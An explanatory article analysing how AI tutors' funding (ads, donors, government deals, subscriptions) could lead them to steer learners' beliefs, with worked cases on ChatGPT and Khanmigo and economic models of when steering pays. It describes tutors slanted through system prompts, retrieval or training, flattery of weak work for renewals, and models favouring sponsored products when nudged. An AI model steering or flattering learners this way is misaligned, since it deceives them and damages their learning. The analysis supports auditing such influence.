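# AI tutor business models and the incentive to steer learners' beliefs

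## What an AI tutor is, and how steering differs from teaching

An AI tutor is a computer system that teaches through conversation. It explains a topic, asks the learner questions and comments on the answers. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it write answers. Some companies sell AI tutors to schools and families. Many students instead do their homework with a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which is also an AI tutor when used this way.

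An AI tutor may be funded by the learner, a school, a government, an advertiser, a donor or the company that owns it, and some of these payers care what learners end up believing. A *sponsor* is a payer other than the learner who gains if learners hold a certain belief or buy a certain thing. For example, a drinks company that helps fund a tutor gains if young people think sugar is harmless, and the worry is that its money changes the lesson. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of influence in product recommendations, such as which flight or camera a chatbot suggests. Conclusions about beliefs on nutrition or history are so far largely inferred from that research.

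### How a tutor is put together

Suppose a student revising for a biology test asks an AI tutor how sugar affects health. A good answer could draw on *The role of sugar-sweetened beverages in the global epidemics of obesity* (Malik and Hu, 2022), which links habitual consumption of sugary drinks with weight gain and a higher risk of type 2 diabetes, cardiovascular disease and some cancers. Whether the student gets such an answer depends on several layers of software, most of which the student can't see.

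An AI tutor runs on a model, which a developer first trains on text. People or other programs then score sample answers, and the training procedure uses the scores as a reward, adjusting the model to give high-scoring kinds of answer more often. The operator, meaning whoever runs the tutor, adds a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the software sends to the model with each question. Learners normally do not see these instructions.

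An AI tutor can be little more than a general chatbot with written instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT that asks guiding questions and gives hints before it gives solutions. OpenAI wrote custom system instructions with teachers and scientists to produce this behaviour. It chose instructions because it could revise them quickly, and it planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) obtained what appears to be the full text by asking ChatGPT for it in several ways and getting the same result each time. The instructions are ordinary prose, and adding one sentence to them can alter every lesson.

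Tutors for a particular course usually add retrieval. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) describes a typical arrangement at a university. Software indexes the teaching materials in a database, converts the student's question into a representation of its meaning, finds the passages that match best and pastes them into the prompt. The model answers from those passages and from what it learned in training. The programming tutor in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) is similar. Its prompt manager receives the student's question and, if the settings allow, the task description and the student's current code. The model then answers from authorised course content under a system prompt that the operator fixed in advance.

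Many tutors also keep a memory of the learner. Study mode, for instance, uses earlier chats to set a lesson at the right level. The screen may show links, suggested next questions or an advertisement alongside the answer.

### Where a sponsor's wish can enter

OpenAI began testing ads alongside ChatGPT's answers in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company labels each ad as sponsored, separates it from the answer, and chooses it based on the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT* (undated), states that advertisers bid in an auction that also weighs relevance, and that accounts OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s get no ads. During the test, OpenAI also barred ads near health topics, so our drinks company could not have bought the space under the sugar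 question. It might have been able to advertise beside a chat about recipes, where OpenAI's own example has ads for meal kits and grocery delivery.

OpenAI also promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. A promise of this kind is a *separation rule*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the services, models and code that select ads are separate from those that generate the reply. That is a reason to think no ad enters an answer while the model is generating it, but it leaves open how the company trained and instructed the model beforehand. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI's New Business Model*, objects that users have no access to training data or fine-tuning (the later rounds of training) and so cannot check whether answers favour a product.

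The distinction between ads and answers has also become less clear since the first test. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* a trial of Sponsored Agents, which lets a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. A student who asked a drinks company's agent the sugar question would get the company's reply in much the same format as a lesson.

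*Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) distinguishes static from generative advertisements. A static advertisement looks the same to every viewer and leaves the surrounding content unchanged. In a generative advertisement, sponsored material is added to the information from which the model composes its reply, so the answer itself changes. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, knew of no publicly documented commercial system with an open auction for space inside the generated text. The routes below are therefore ones a sponsor could use, but nobody has shown that tutors on the market use them.

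Retrieval is probably the easiest of these routes to picture. Wu and Bao imagine scientific publishers paying an AI research assistant to favour their articles, which they call paid visibility. They do not consider this harmful in itself, since it might bring in more credible sources, but they point out that the same arrangement could serve a political agenda. In the tutor's case, the drinks company pays to have a review it funded ranked above Malik and Hu's. The model then faithfully summarises what it receives, and nothing in the reply looks out of place. Qiu and Mei note that outsiders can rarely access the ranking scores that would reveal the bias.

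A company might steer a tutor by adding one line to the system prompt, telling it to stress exercise and personal choice when diet comes up. Models tend to follow such instructions when they concern products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an experiment in which most of 23 models, after a soft nudge, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. Steering through memory is slower. Qiu and Mei observe that a commercial signal in an agent's persistent memory affects every later conversation and doesn't expire on its own. A stored note that a student "likes the energy-balance explanation" could therefore influence a whole year of biology lessons.

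Training is the deepest level at which a tutor can be made to steer. Wu and Bao sketch how a developer could teach a model to place ads well, first by giving it example answers to imitate and then by using each user's reaction to an ad as the reward. If training rewarded the tutor whenever a student responded warmly to a mention of the drink, it would mention the drink more often, and there would be no written instruction for an auditor to find. The company could also supply training text, for example by giving the developer thousands of free worksheets about exercise.

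Wu and Bao also describe how steering can happen by accident. Developers collect users' feedback on answers and train the next model on it. If some of those answers contained unmarked sponsored content, the next model may reproduce the sponsor's slant after the contract has ended. This can cause *drift*, steering that builds up through many small product changes without anyone deciding on it.

### Defining steering by what would have happened otherwise

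Teaching is supposed to change what pupils believe, so influence on beliefs cannot distinguish steering from teaching. Falsehood cannot distinguish them either, because a tutor can mislead pupils about sugar by saying only true things about exercise.

A more promising test asks about causes: would the tutor have taught this had the sponsor not paid? *Steering*, then, is a change in what the tutor teaches that serves a sponsor and that would not have happened without the sponsor's payment or favour. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence along the same lines, as a shift in a model's output that serves an identifiable commercial interest, measured against the output without the intervention. In their notation the effect is

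P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

where x is the promoted product, u the user's preferences, c the conversation and π the intervention. The "do" marks that someone has set the condition deliberately, as in an experiment, and the empty set stands for leaving the system alone. For a tutor, x can be any feature of the teaching. Take the statement that soft drinks are a major source of added sugar. If it turned up in 90 of 100 answers without the company's money and in 55 of 100 with it (invented figures), the effect would be minus 35 percentage points. One answer could not show this, because a model's replies vary from run to run.

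The natural way to measure steering is a *paired test*, which puts the same question to the tutor under two conditions that differ only in the sponsor's interest. If that interest is written into the system prompt, a tester can easily delete the line and ask again. If it comes from the training data, the tester would have to train a second model without the sponsor's texts. Learners can't make the comparison because they see only one of the two answers, and they may not be inclined to doubt it. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) reviews decades of work on automation and concludes that novices tend to rely on such systems too much and experts too little.

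The words "had the sponsor not paid" have to mean that the same tutor had the same budget from someone with no stake in what learners think about sugar. If they meant that the money was missing, then every sentence from a tutor half funded by the drinks company would count as steering, because without that money there might be no tutor. The same-budget baseline is partly imaginary, and people will disagree about it in borderline cases. Qiu and Mei list constructing neutral baselines among the unsolved problems of their field.

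Steering, under this definition, is not always bad. Qiu and Mei acknowledge that some commercial influence helps users by showing them relevant products or credible evidence. Calling something steering is a claim about its cause, and whether it is acceptable is a separate question. The vaccine lesson shows why it helps to separate the two questions.

### Hard cases

A health agency pays for an accurate lesson on vaccines. The agency is a sponsor because it wants learners to believe that vaccination is worthwhile. A competent author would presumably write the same lesson with a disinterested donor's money, so the agency has not steered the content. It has steered the timetable, because without its grant the tutor might have spent that half hour on something else. Most people will find this harmless, especially if the tutor names the funder. But if the agency's officials had asked the author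 to drop a paragraph on rare side effects that would otherwise have stayed in, the agency would have steered the content, even if the cause was good.

A model's answers may lean to one side in politics because of its training text or the tastes of the people who scored its answers, even though nobody paid for the lean. This is bias, not steering, though it may mislead learners just as badly. Qiu and Mei call the distinction inherently ambiguous, because paid framing and a model's own bias both work through emphasis and omission. An auditor with only transcripts could not tell them apart. Bias can also become steering if the operator discovers a lean it would normally correct but leaves it alone because a large customer likes it.

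The definition of steering covers owners who impose their personal views on a tutor. This can resemble editorial freedom because the owner pays no one to do it, but the owner keeps the tutor running and gains, even if only in satisfaction or political influence, when learners come to agree. The baseline is harder to set than for an outside sponsor, because there is no version of the tutor without an owner. A workable substitute is the answer the same staff would have produced under their usual standards, which an earlier version of the tutor or an internal message may show.

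Flattery can be steering even when the learner is the only customer. Suppose a tutor praises weak essays because students who feel clever renew their subscriptions. This is steering because the owner profits from what students believe about their own progress. Encouragement that keeps a discouraged student working is ordinary good teaching. The test is whether a tutor whose income did not depend on renewals would have given the same praise. If the flattery arose unintentionally from repeated training on users' ratings, it is drift.

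Finally, the drinks company might pay only to influence which topics the tutor covers, leaving its answers unchanged. The health unit might then have five lessons on exercise and none on drinks. A student who asked about sugar would still get an honest reply, but few students ask about things that no lesson has raised. This is plainly steering, even though a fact-checker would find nothing false. Qiu and Mei remark that current quality measures largely fail to detect omissions. Some tutor designs would make this kind of steering easier to catch. *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (2026) describes one in which a separate layer of explicit rules determines what content to present and in what order, and the language model only words the result. A sponsor's change to the selection would have to appear in those rules, where someone could read it.

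### Neighbours of steering

A labelled advertisement beside an answer is not steering if it leaves the answer unchanged. The student can see who placed it and discount the message. The definition also excludes manipulation by outsiders who have not paid for it. Qiu and Mei cite research in which website owners made their pages up to roughly 40% more visible in model-generated answers by adding citations, quotations and statistics. A drinks company could do this to its own site, and the result might closely resemble steering. But there would be no contract or payment to trace, and the remedy would be better security for the tutor.

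An honest error is one that a sponsor did not cause. If the tutor says that sugar has no effect on teeth, the drinks company benefits by chance, and calling the mistake anything worse would require evidence linking it to the company's money.

Ordinary curriculum choice is the part of teaching most similar to steering. A school that teaches digestion before genetics shapes what its pupils know at a given time, but it wants them to learn the subject and gains nothing from their holding one belief about digestion over another. That changes when a school or ministry has a stake in the content, as when a government pays for a history tutor whose syllabus leaves out that government's abuses. The government is then a sponsor like any other, and the question, as with other sponsors, is what the tutor would have taught if the money had come from someone with nothing to hide.

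## Finding out who pays for a tutor and what they get

To judge whether a tutor steers learners' beliefs, an evaluator first has to know who might want it to. This requires listing every *payer*, meaning anyone whose money or favours keep the tutor running, and finding out what each one gets in return and whether it would gain from learners holding particular beliefs. Much of this information is in public documents, which can show that a payer has a motive but not that it has acted on it.

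### What each kind of payer buys

Tutors make money in roughly eight ways, and most combine several. The last column of the table lists learner beliefs that would suit each kind of payer. These are inferences from the payers' interests, not findings about any tutor.

| Source of money | Who pays | What they get | Beliefs they could want changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner subscription | The learner or a parent | Lessons, higher usage limits, often no ads | Little about the subject itself, but the owner gains if learners think they are improving and still need the tutor |
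| School or university licence | A school, district or university | Accounts for all pupils, controls, progress reports | That the school teaches well, or that a contested topic has only one respectable side |
| Advertising | Companies with something to sell | Attention while the learner is thinking about a related topic, then clicks and sales | That a product is good, harmless or necessary |
| Referral fees | Shops, course providers, colleges | A customer, in return for a commission | That the learner needs this book, course or degree |
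| Use of data | Often the owner, through another of its businesses | Material for training models or targeting ads elsewhere | That telling the tutor more about oneself is normal and safe |
| Donations | Foundations, companies, wealthy people | Reputation, and sometimes a say in what the tutor covers | That the donor's industry or cause does good |
| Government deal | A ministry, or a company that gives its service away | Tuition for many pupils at once; for the company, a country's pupils as users | That the government, its policies or its past deserve approval |
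| Free student access | The owner, out of other income | Habits that may later bring subscriptions or ad views | That this company's product is the natural one to use |

Some of these payments are easy to miss because they happen away from the lesson. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, note that Meta uses people's conversations with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps. A student who does homework with Meta's chatbot might therefore see nothing commercial in the chat but see a related ad on Instagram that evening. The payer is an advertiser that has never dealt with a tutor.

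Donors can also shape a tutor by giving its operator materials rather than money. In September 2026 Learning Commons, a non-profit backed by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, launched a platform of free datasets, curricula and evaluation tools for people who build classroom AI. Apfel reports in *Learning Commons Launches Open Platform for K-12 Edtech* that critics question whether a private organisation should shape school infrastructure this way. The materials are useful to developers, who find it slow and expensive to work state standards into their products. But if a tutor retrieves its lessons from a free curriculum, those lessons reflect the funder's choices about what to include, and the operator's accounts would show no payment.

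### How to trace the money

The order below puts the quickest documents first.

1. **Fix the exact product and plan.** The same tutor can have different payers on its free, paid and school versions. Write down which one the learners use, in which country, and whether they log in.
2. **Read the terms of service and the privacy policy.** Look for what the operator may do with conversations, which other companies receive data and whether the operator may change the service without asking.
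3. **Read the advertising and commerce policies.** Note who may buy, where ads may appear and the exact wording of any separation rule. Save a dated copy, because companies rewrite these pages.
4. **Find the accounts.** A company with publicly traded shares files annual reports that usually split revenue by source. American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which separates donations from sales.
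5. **Trace donations from both ends.** Charities in the United States can withhold donors' names from the public copy of their return, but foundations have to list the grants they make. Searching the donors' filings for the tutor's owner can turn up gifts that the owner doesn't name.
6. **Get the public contracts.** When a school district or ministry buys a tutor, procurement records or a freedom-of-information request may produce the agreement, including who may edit the tutor's instructions.
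7. **Ask about favours and commissions.** Free computing, discounted access to a model and referral fees often appear only in a line of thanks or a partner agreement.

A published policy gives an investigator only some of the information needed to trace referral fees. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) set out which products and merchants may appear in ChatGPT's shopping features. Any commission would be between OpenAI and the merchant, so the investigator has to ask one of them about it. The same applies to a tutor that recommends an exam course and links to its checkout page.

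These steps produce a record with one line for each payer, listing what it pays, what it gets, what it might want learners to believe, and which document supports each entry. Blanks are worth recording too, because they show what to ask the seller.

### ChatGPT at the end of 2026

ChatGPT is probably the most important case, since so many students use it and its funding has changed quickly. OpenAI may show ads to adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, so paying does not guarantee an ad-free service. It shows none on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu, the version for educational institutions. Someone on the Free plan can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages and features.

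OpenAI's stated separation rule is that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" them. By default, the chat model does not receive the ad shown below its reply. A lesson can still affect which ad appears. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what a user wants over several turns of conversation so that the system can run an auction for the ad space. OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks, and never the conversations.

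The second half of that rule covers advertisers but not OpenAI, which earns more when conversations reach subjects that advertisers will pay for, whether or not any advertiser has asked for that. The broader statement that ads don't influence answers would cover this case if OpenAI applies it to its own product decisions. OpenAI also promises not to optimise for time spent and to put user trust ahead of revenue. An investigator should record each of these promises separately, because they would need different evidence to check.

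#### Who may advertise

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, treat ads that sell products differently from ads that try to change beliefs. OpenAI mainly accepts ads for consumer goods, local services, travel, entertainment, digital products and education. It refuses ads that argue for or against a politician, a public policy (such as climate policy) or a side in a contested social issue. It also refuses all ads from government bodies, including public service announcements, so the health agency from the vaccine example couldn't buy one.

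An oil company therefore can't use an ad to argue against a carbon tax, though it could presumably advertise engine oil. The closest OpenAI comes to letting advertisers pay to promote a belief is allowing approved health advertisers in the United States to run disease-awareness campaigns that avoid policy advocacy. A company that sells a treatment could gain from such a campaign. Students are likely to see more ordinary ads. A test-preparation firm, for example, may advertise, and it gains if a student revising for an exam decides that revision alone won't be enough.

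OpenAI has loosened these rules as the business has grown. In August, Search Engine Journal reported that the company was approving some finance and health advertisers one at a time but still refused ads for legal advice. By November, licensed lawyers in the United States could buy them.

The November rules may also allow ads under our biology student's question about sugar. OpenAI's earlier rule kept ads away from health topics. The current page excludes a narrower set of conversations, those about a sensitive condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, or about serious mental distress. A general question about how sugar affects the body doesn't obviously fit that description, and soft drinks look like the kind of consumer goods OpenAI accepts ads for. OpenAI adds that an educational framing does not automatically make a conversation eligible for ads. To find out whether ads appear,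 someone would have to ask the question many times on an adult Free account.

#### How much the ads are worth

On 31 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that its ads had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion, less than 200 days after launch. A run rate scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year, so OpenAI had not yet received that much. In most campaigns, advertisers pay per click or let the system optimise for an outcome such as a purchase. In a passage addressed to marketers, OpenAI lists "learning a new language" among the goals people bring to ChatGPT. It also says in the announcement that it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

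The investment research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's total annualised revenue at $40 billion in July, with more than half coming from business customers. On these numbers, ads would be about a fortieth of revenue, and OpenAI does not depend on advertisers today.

OpenAI may come to depend on ads. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, from a source who knew of presentations to investors, that OpenAI expected ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $25 billion in 2028 and $100 billion in 2030, when it hoped to have 2.75 billion weekly users. The 2030 target is about $36 a year for each weekly user, compared with about $1 at the August run rate, when about a billion people used ChatGPT each week. These targets were meant to impress investors, and OpenAI may miss them. Still, a school that signs a five-year agreement should consider the owner's plans as well as its current finances. These figures don't show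 whether the extra revenue would make steering worthwhile.

#### Whether teenagers see ads

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The service includes study mode, quizzes and reminders that appear when a teenager seems to be using the chatbot to avoid doing an assignment. The announcement doesn't mention advertising, but OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, an undated comparison of the adult and teenage versions, states that ads "are not currently shown to teens in any tier".

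At present, then, a teenager whose account is correctly classified does not see ads, but other teenagers might, for two reasons. First, OpenAI estimates age from signals such as the topics a person discusses and the times of day they log on, and the estimate will sometimes mistake a teenager for an adult. Second, Digiday reports that advertisers in the United States can reach people who have not logged in, and these people have no account for OpenAI to identify as under 18. OpenAI says that ads in logged-out use are suitable for all audiences, which limits the ads a 15-year-old might see there but doesn't rule them out.

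Teenagers who see no ads are still valuable to OpenAI, because a student who has relied on ChatGPT throughout school can be shown ads, or pay to avoid them, after turning 18. OpenAI reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. EMARKETER's *Tomorrow's consumers are growing up on ChatGPT* cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used ChatGPT, and calls them the next generation of consumers. EMARKETER sells market research to advertisers, so it has a commercial interest in describing teenagers this way.

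### Tutors without advertisements

A subscription-funded tutor can have a conflict of interest even without advertisers, because its owner needs customers to renew. The easiest way to earn a renewal is to teach well, so payment by the learner probably creates less conflict than any other source of income. But a conflict remains when what satisfies the learner doesn't help them learn, as with the praise for weak essays in the previous section. When a parent pays, the tutor also has to satisfy someone who sees only reports of the lessons, and writing an optimistic report is easier than helping the pupil improve.

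Duolingo, the language-learning app, earns most of its revenue from subscriptions but also has other sources of income. Its 2024 annual report attributes roughly four fifths of revenue to subscriptions and most of the rest to ads shown to free users, in-app purchases and an English test that people take to apply to universities. The test gives the company an interest in learners believing that its certificate is worth having. Homework apps often belong to a larger company whose main income comes from other products. Photomath, which solves maths problems from a photograph, sells subscriptions, but Google owns it, so an investigator would also have to look at what Google does with the data and whether the app leads pupils towards Google's other products.

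A platform's advertising can raise the price of its ad-free plans. Ji and colleagues model a single platform that chooses the answer quality, amount of advertising, and price of each plan. In the model, ads make the service less useful to consumers but bring in money, and better answers make the ads more valuable. Some of the people who value quality least benefit, because they get a useful service that a platform funded only by subscriptions wouldn't offer them. People on ad-free plans do worse. The platform makes its middle plans worse than it otherwise would, which leaves premium customers with a less attractive alternative, so it can charge them more for the same service. The model assumes a monopoly, and ChatGPT has competitors, so the effect may be smaller or absent in practice. The model still gives schools a reason to look at a company's ad-supported plans even when they are buying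 a different one.

A vendor that licenses a tutor to schools has an incentive to please the buyer. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* reports that Microsoft made safety and privacy commitments for AI in schools in December 2026, while parents around the country were campaigning to keep AI out of classrooms. Here the incentive worked as one would hope, since Microsoft responded to customers' worries with promises. The same incentive could lead a vendor to remove a topic that embarrasses a district, or to keep a lesson on evolution vague to suit a large customer. Pupils use the tutor every day but have no say in whether the school renews the licence.

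Google licenses Gemini, its family of AI models, to schools alongside the classroom software many of them already use. In 2025 it also gave university students in several countries a free year of its paid AI plan. The offer is worth its cost to Google if enough of those students stay on as paying customers or ask for Gemini when they get jobs. Google's most direct incentive is therefore to steer what learners believe about its own products, and an auditor might look for this in a lesson on how to choose an AI system.

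#### National deals

Government agreements can give a whole generation of pupils access to one company's model. In February 2025 OpenAI and Estonia announced that secondary-school pupils would get ChatGPT Edu through a public-private programme called AI Leap, starting with the tenth and eleventh grades that September. In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI announced a partnership with El Salvador to bring its chatbot Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years.

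The two announcements are similar, but they suggest different things to check. Estonia's program has public-private funding, so local companies may be paying for it along with the state and OpenAI. In El Salvador, the government could gain from what pupils believe about its record, for instance in a civics lesson on its mass arrests of suspected gang members. Musk, who controls xAI, also takes public positions on politics, so he belongs on the list of possible sponsors. Neither the government's interest nor Musk's proves that anyone has altered a lesson.

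The agreements matter more than the announcements, and a deal can change after it is announced. A ministry's auditor should check who pays once an introductory period ends, what the company may do with pupils' conversations, and whose staff can edit the system prompt. A contract that bans advertising does little to protect pupils from being steered if the government can edit the prompt and nobody outside can read it.

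### Working through one tutor: Khanmigo

Khanmigo is the AI tutor of Khan Academy, an American non-profit known for its free online lessons. Because a charity runs it and it carries few or no ads, it is a fair test of how much the procedure can find when there is no obvious payer.

**Product and plans.** In 2024 a family could subscribe to Khan Academy's tutor for about $4 a month, and Microsoft donated computing that helped make a version free for teachers. Khan Academy also offers a plan for school districts. So even before checking the accounts, we know that families, districts and a technology company help pay for the tutor.

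**Accounts.** ProPublica's *Khan Academy Inc* collects the charity's tax returns. In the year to June 2025, Khan Academy took in $117.5 million, of which 77.0% came from contributions and 18.9% from program services, meaning money a charity earns from its work. Those earnings were $22.2 million, up from $12.1 million in calendar year 2023, so customers are becoming a more important source of revenue. The charity changed its financial year after the filing that ended in December 2023. The next filing, which ends in June 2024, evidently covers only six months, so its revenue of $28.1 million is not comparable with the full-year figures.

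**Donors.** Khan Academy's *Supporters* groups donors by size of gift. Donors of $10 million or more over the years include Google, Bank of America, the Gates Foundation and the ExxonMobil Foundation. The ExxonMobil Foundation and General Motors each gave at least $1 million between July 2024 and June 2025. In the same year, Shell's Indian business gave between $500,000 and $1 million, and the bank Capital One gave between $250,000 and $500,000.

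Among these donors, an oil company could prefer a mild account of climate change, and a bank could prefer lessons on credit that focus on using it well and barely cover fees. But many of the gifts may have paid for mathematics exercises, where an oil company has little to gain. Having so many donors also helps, since a charity that can do without any one of them can refuse a bad request.

Grantable's *Khan Academy Inc*, a summary compiled from grantmakers' tax filings, lists $13.6 million from the ExxonMobil Foundation between 2023 and 2025. If the periods match, that is about 7% of the $195 million in contributions that Khan Academy reported from January 2023 to June 2025. Someone would notice if this funding stopped, but losing it probably wouldn't threaten the organisation.

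Grantable also records $12.7 million from the Walton Family Foundation. Lifetime gifts of that size would put the foundation in the top group on Khan Academy's own donor list, but its name does not appear there. It may be one of the four anonymous donors on the list, or Grantable may have made a mistake. The foundation's own tax return would show which is correct. The largest funder in Grantable's data, at $17.1 million, is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It distributes money on behalf of many individual donors, so the filing identifies the intermediary but not the person who chose the gift.

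Google and Microsoft are both listed as giving Khan Academy in-kind support, meaning gifts of goods or services. Google is also a founding partner and now builds products with the charity. *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms* (Carter, 2026) announces visual aids and teacher-controlled practice materials that run on Gemini. Google is therefore both a donor and a supplier, and it gains when schools get used to its models.

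**Control.** Some of the people who fund the organisation also have a formal say in how it runs. Ann Doerr, who chairs the board, and Carlos Rodriguez-Pastor, a director, are both among the donors of $10 million or more. Major donors often sit on charity boards, and they may well be the people most anxious to protect the charity's reputation.

We still don't know who pays for Khanmigo itself. The tax returns cover all of Khan Academy, including its videos, exercises and app for small children, and don't list the tutor's funding separately, so a donor might have paid for most of Khanmigo or none of it. Four anonymous donors each gave at least $1 million in the latest year, so at least $4 million came from people whose interests an outsider can't assess, and the total could be much larger. The lists don't put a value on the free services from Google and Microsoft or show what the companies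 asked for in return.

The next place to look is the full financial statements in Khan Academy's annual reports. American charities must show in such statements how much of their money comes with donors' restrictions on its use. A school district would then have to ask Khan Academy directly for the agreements behind any gift or free service that supports Khanmigo, and for the names of the people who can change Khanmigo's instructions.

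## Working out when steering would pay

A payer's motive leads to steering only if the payer thinks changing the lessons is worth the money and the tutor's operator thinks the money is worth the risk. Economists have for decades studied a similar bargain at newspapers and broadcasters, which also take money from companies that care what the audience sees.

### What advertising does to a newspaper or a channel

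A television channel that lives on advertising works in a *two-sided market*, a market in which one firm serves two groups and sets terms for each with the other in mind. Viewers watch for nothing, and advertisers pay to reach them. Anderson and Coate (2005), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, model such a market with two channels. A viewer who watches a channel carrying *a* advertisements gets a benefit of

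β − γa − τλ

where β is the value of a perfectly suited programme, γ is the annoyance of each advertisement, λ is the distance between the programme and the viewer's taste, and τ is how much that distance matters. The channel picks the number of advertisements that earns it the most, knowing that each extra one drives some viewers to the other channel or away from the television.

The market can produce too many advertisements or too few. Channels consider viewers' annoyance only to the extent that it makes people leave, so they show too many advertisements when viewers find them very annoying. When viewers hardly mind them, channels show too few. Each channel is the only way to reach its own audience, so it limits advertising space to keep the price up. Close competition for viewers also reduces the number of advertisements.

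That discipline works because viewers can see the advertisements. Anderson and Coate assume that viewers know how many each channel carries, and they don't model advertisers influencing the programmes. A learner who can't see a slant in a tutor has no reason to leave because of it, so the operator loses no learners by adding one.

Ellman and Germano (2009), in *What do the Papers Sell?*, bring content into the picture. Their newspaper chooses how accurately to cover a topic, from r = 0 (not at all) to r = 1 (fully). Readers want accuracy. Advertisers want readers, but an accurately informed reader can be worth less to them, as when someone has just read about global warming and then sees a car advertisement. A newspaper with no rivals earns

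cx + ραx(1 − tr)

where c is the cover price, x the number of readers, α the amount of advertising, ρ the paper's share of what the advertising is worth, and t the strength of the advertisers' dislike of accuracy. The first term is money from readers and the second is money from advertisers, which shrinks as r rises.

In an earlier draft, Ellman and Germano (2006) give an example with two kinds of reader, one much keener on news than the other. While α is small, the newspaper reports with full accuracy and charges the keen readers 5/8. When α reaches 0.97, it cuts its accuracy to 3/7 and its price to 3/56, so that everyone buys it. From α = 4, the newspaper is free and its accuracy is 3/8, the lowest the keen readers will accept.

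With a second newspaper, however, enough advertising removes the bias. When there is little advertising, one paper reports accurately and the other less accurately. Once α passes 0.97, both report everything accurately and charge readers nothing. Each reader then brings in so much advertising money that losing readers to a more accurate rival would cost a paper more than it would earn by pleasing advertisers.

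This result may not carry over to tutors, because it fails when advertisers can credibly threaten to leave any paper that reports too accurately. In the same example, with such threats, accuracy at both papers falls to 3/8 once α reaches about 1.54. Ellman and Germano mention a letter in which the carmaker Chrysler required about a hundred newspapers and magazines to warn it in advance of provocative content. The argument applies to anyone who can withdraw a large sum, including a government that subsidises a paper or buys subscriptions in bulk. A large donor to a tutor, or a ministry that licenses one for a whole country, is in much the same position.

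The result also reverses if newspapers can pay people to read them. The less accurate paper earns more from advertisers, passes some of that money on to readers and attracts all of them. AI tutors don't pay students, but one with sponsors could offer more free messages or a better model than an unsponsored rival can afford, and students might well choose it for that reason.

Finally, readers can punish bias only if they notice it. Ellman and Germano observe that if readers had no way of judging accuracy, the single newspaper in their model would reduce accuracy to zero as soon as it had any advertising. They regard this as an extreme case, since newspaper readers usually have other sources. A student new to a topic is closer to that extreme.

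### A rule for a single decision

An operator considering one sponsor's offer can compare three quantities. B is what the sponsor's payment or favour is worth to the operator. The chance that somebody discovers the steering and makes it public is p, and L is what the operator would then lose in customers, other funding, legal costs and contractual damages. Steering pays when

B > p × L

In a hypothetical case where a drinks company offers $1 million and discovery would cost the operator $30 million, the break-even chance of discovery, p, is 1/30, or about 3.3%. At a 2% chance, the expected loss is $600,000, so the operator comes out $400,000 ahead on average. At 10%, the expected loss is $3 million, so even an operator with no scruples should turn the offer down.

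Many operators have scruples, and a cautious firm would want an expected return far above break-even before risking $30 million. The rule therefore measures the financial incentive to steer rather than the likelihood that a firm will do it, and an auditor can use it to decide where to look first.

Whether steering pays also depends on how long it lasts. If the $1 million is a single payment for worksheets that go into the training data, the slant may stay in the model for years. A 2% chance of discovery each year becomes 9.6% over five years, which raises the expected loss to $2.9 million, more than the payment. If the company instead pays $1 million every year for a line in the system prompt, the operator can delete the line when the payments stop, and the deal is profitable each year. However, a slant in the training data leaves no instruction to find, so its yearly chance of discovery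 may be lower.

Competing sponsors may want the same thing, in which case their influence doesn't cancel out. Ellman and Germano point out that a report on the dangers of smoking hurts every tobacco company. At a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss from an omission is $3 million, so one drinks company's $1 million is too little. But if four companies each pay $1 million for the same omission, they bring in $4 million. There is still only one omission to discover, although more people know about it.

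L also has a limit, because a firm can't lose more than it is worth. For a start-up worth $5 million, the same $1 million offer pays if the chance of discovery is below 20%. A famous company has more to lose but also attracts bigger offers.

With real tutors, an auditor will rarely know p but can often put limits on B and L. Khan Academy's accounts, for example, are public, and the ExxonMobil Foundation supplied roughly 7% of the contributions it recently received. The foundation could threaten to leave unless Khanmigo was less critical of fossil fuels, though there is no evidence that it has done so. If discovery would drive away every other donor, giving in would pay only if p were below about 7.5%. If discovery would drive away only a fifth of their money, the break-even rises to about 37%. The judgement depends heavily on how donors would react, which tax returns don't show.

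### Why tutoring may be more tempting than news

#### Learners can't check what they don't yet know

A learner uses a tutor because the tutor knows more. Someone who buys poor headphones notices within a week, but a student who leaves school believing that sugar is harmless may not learn otherwise for decades, if ever.

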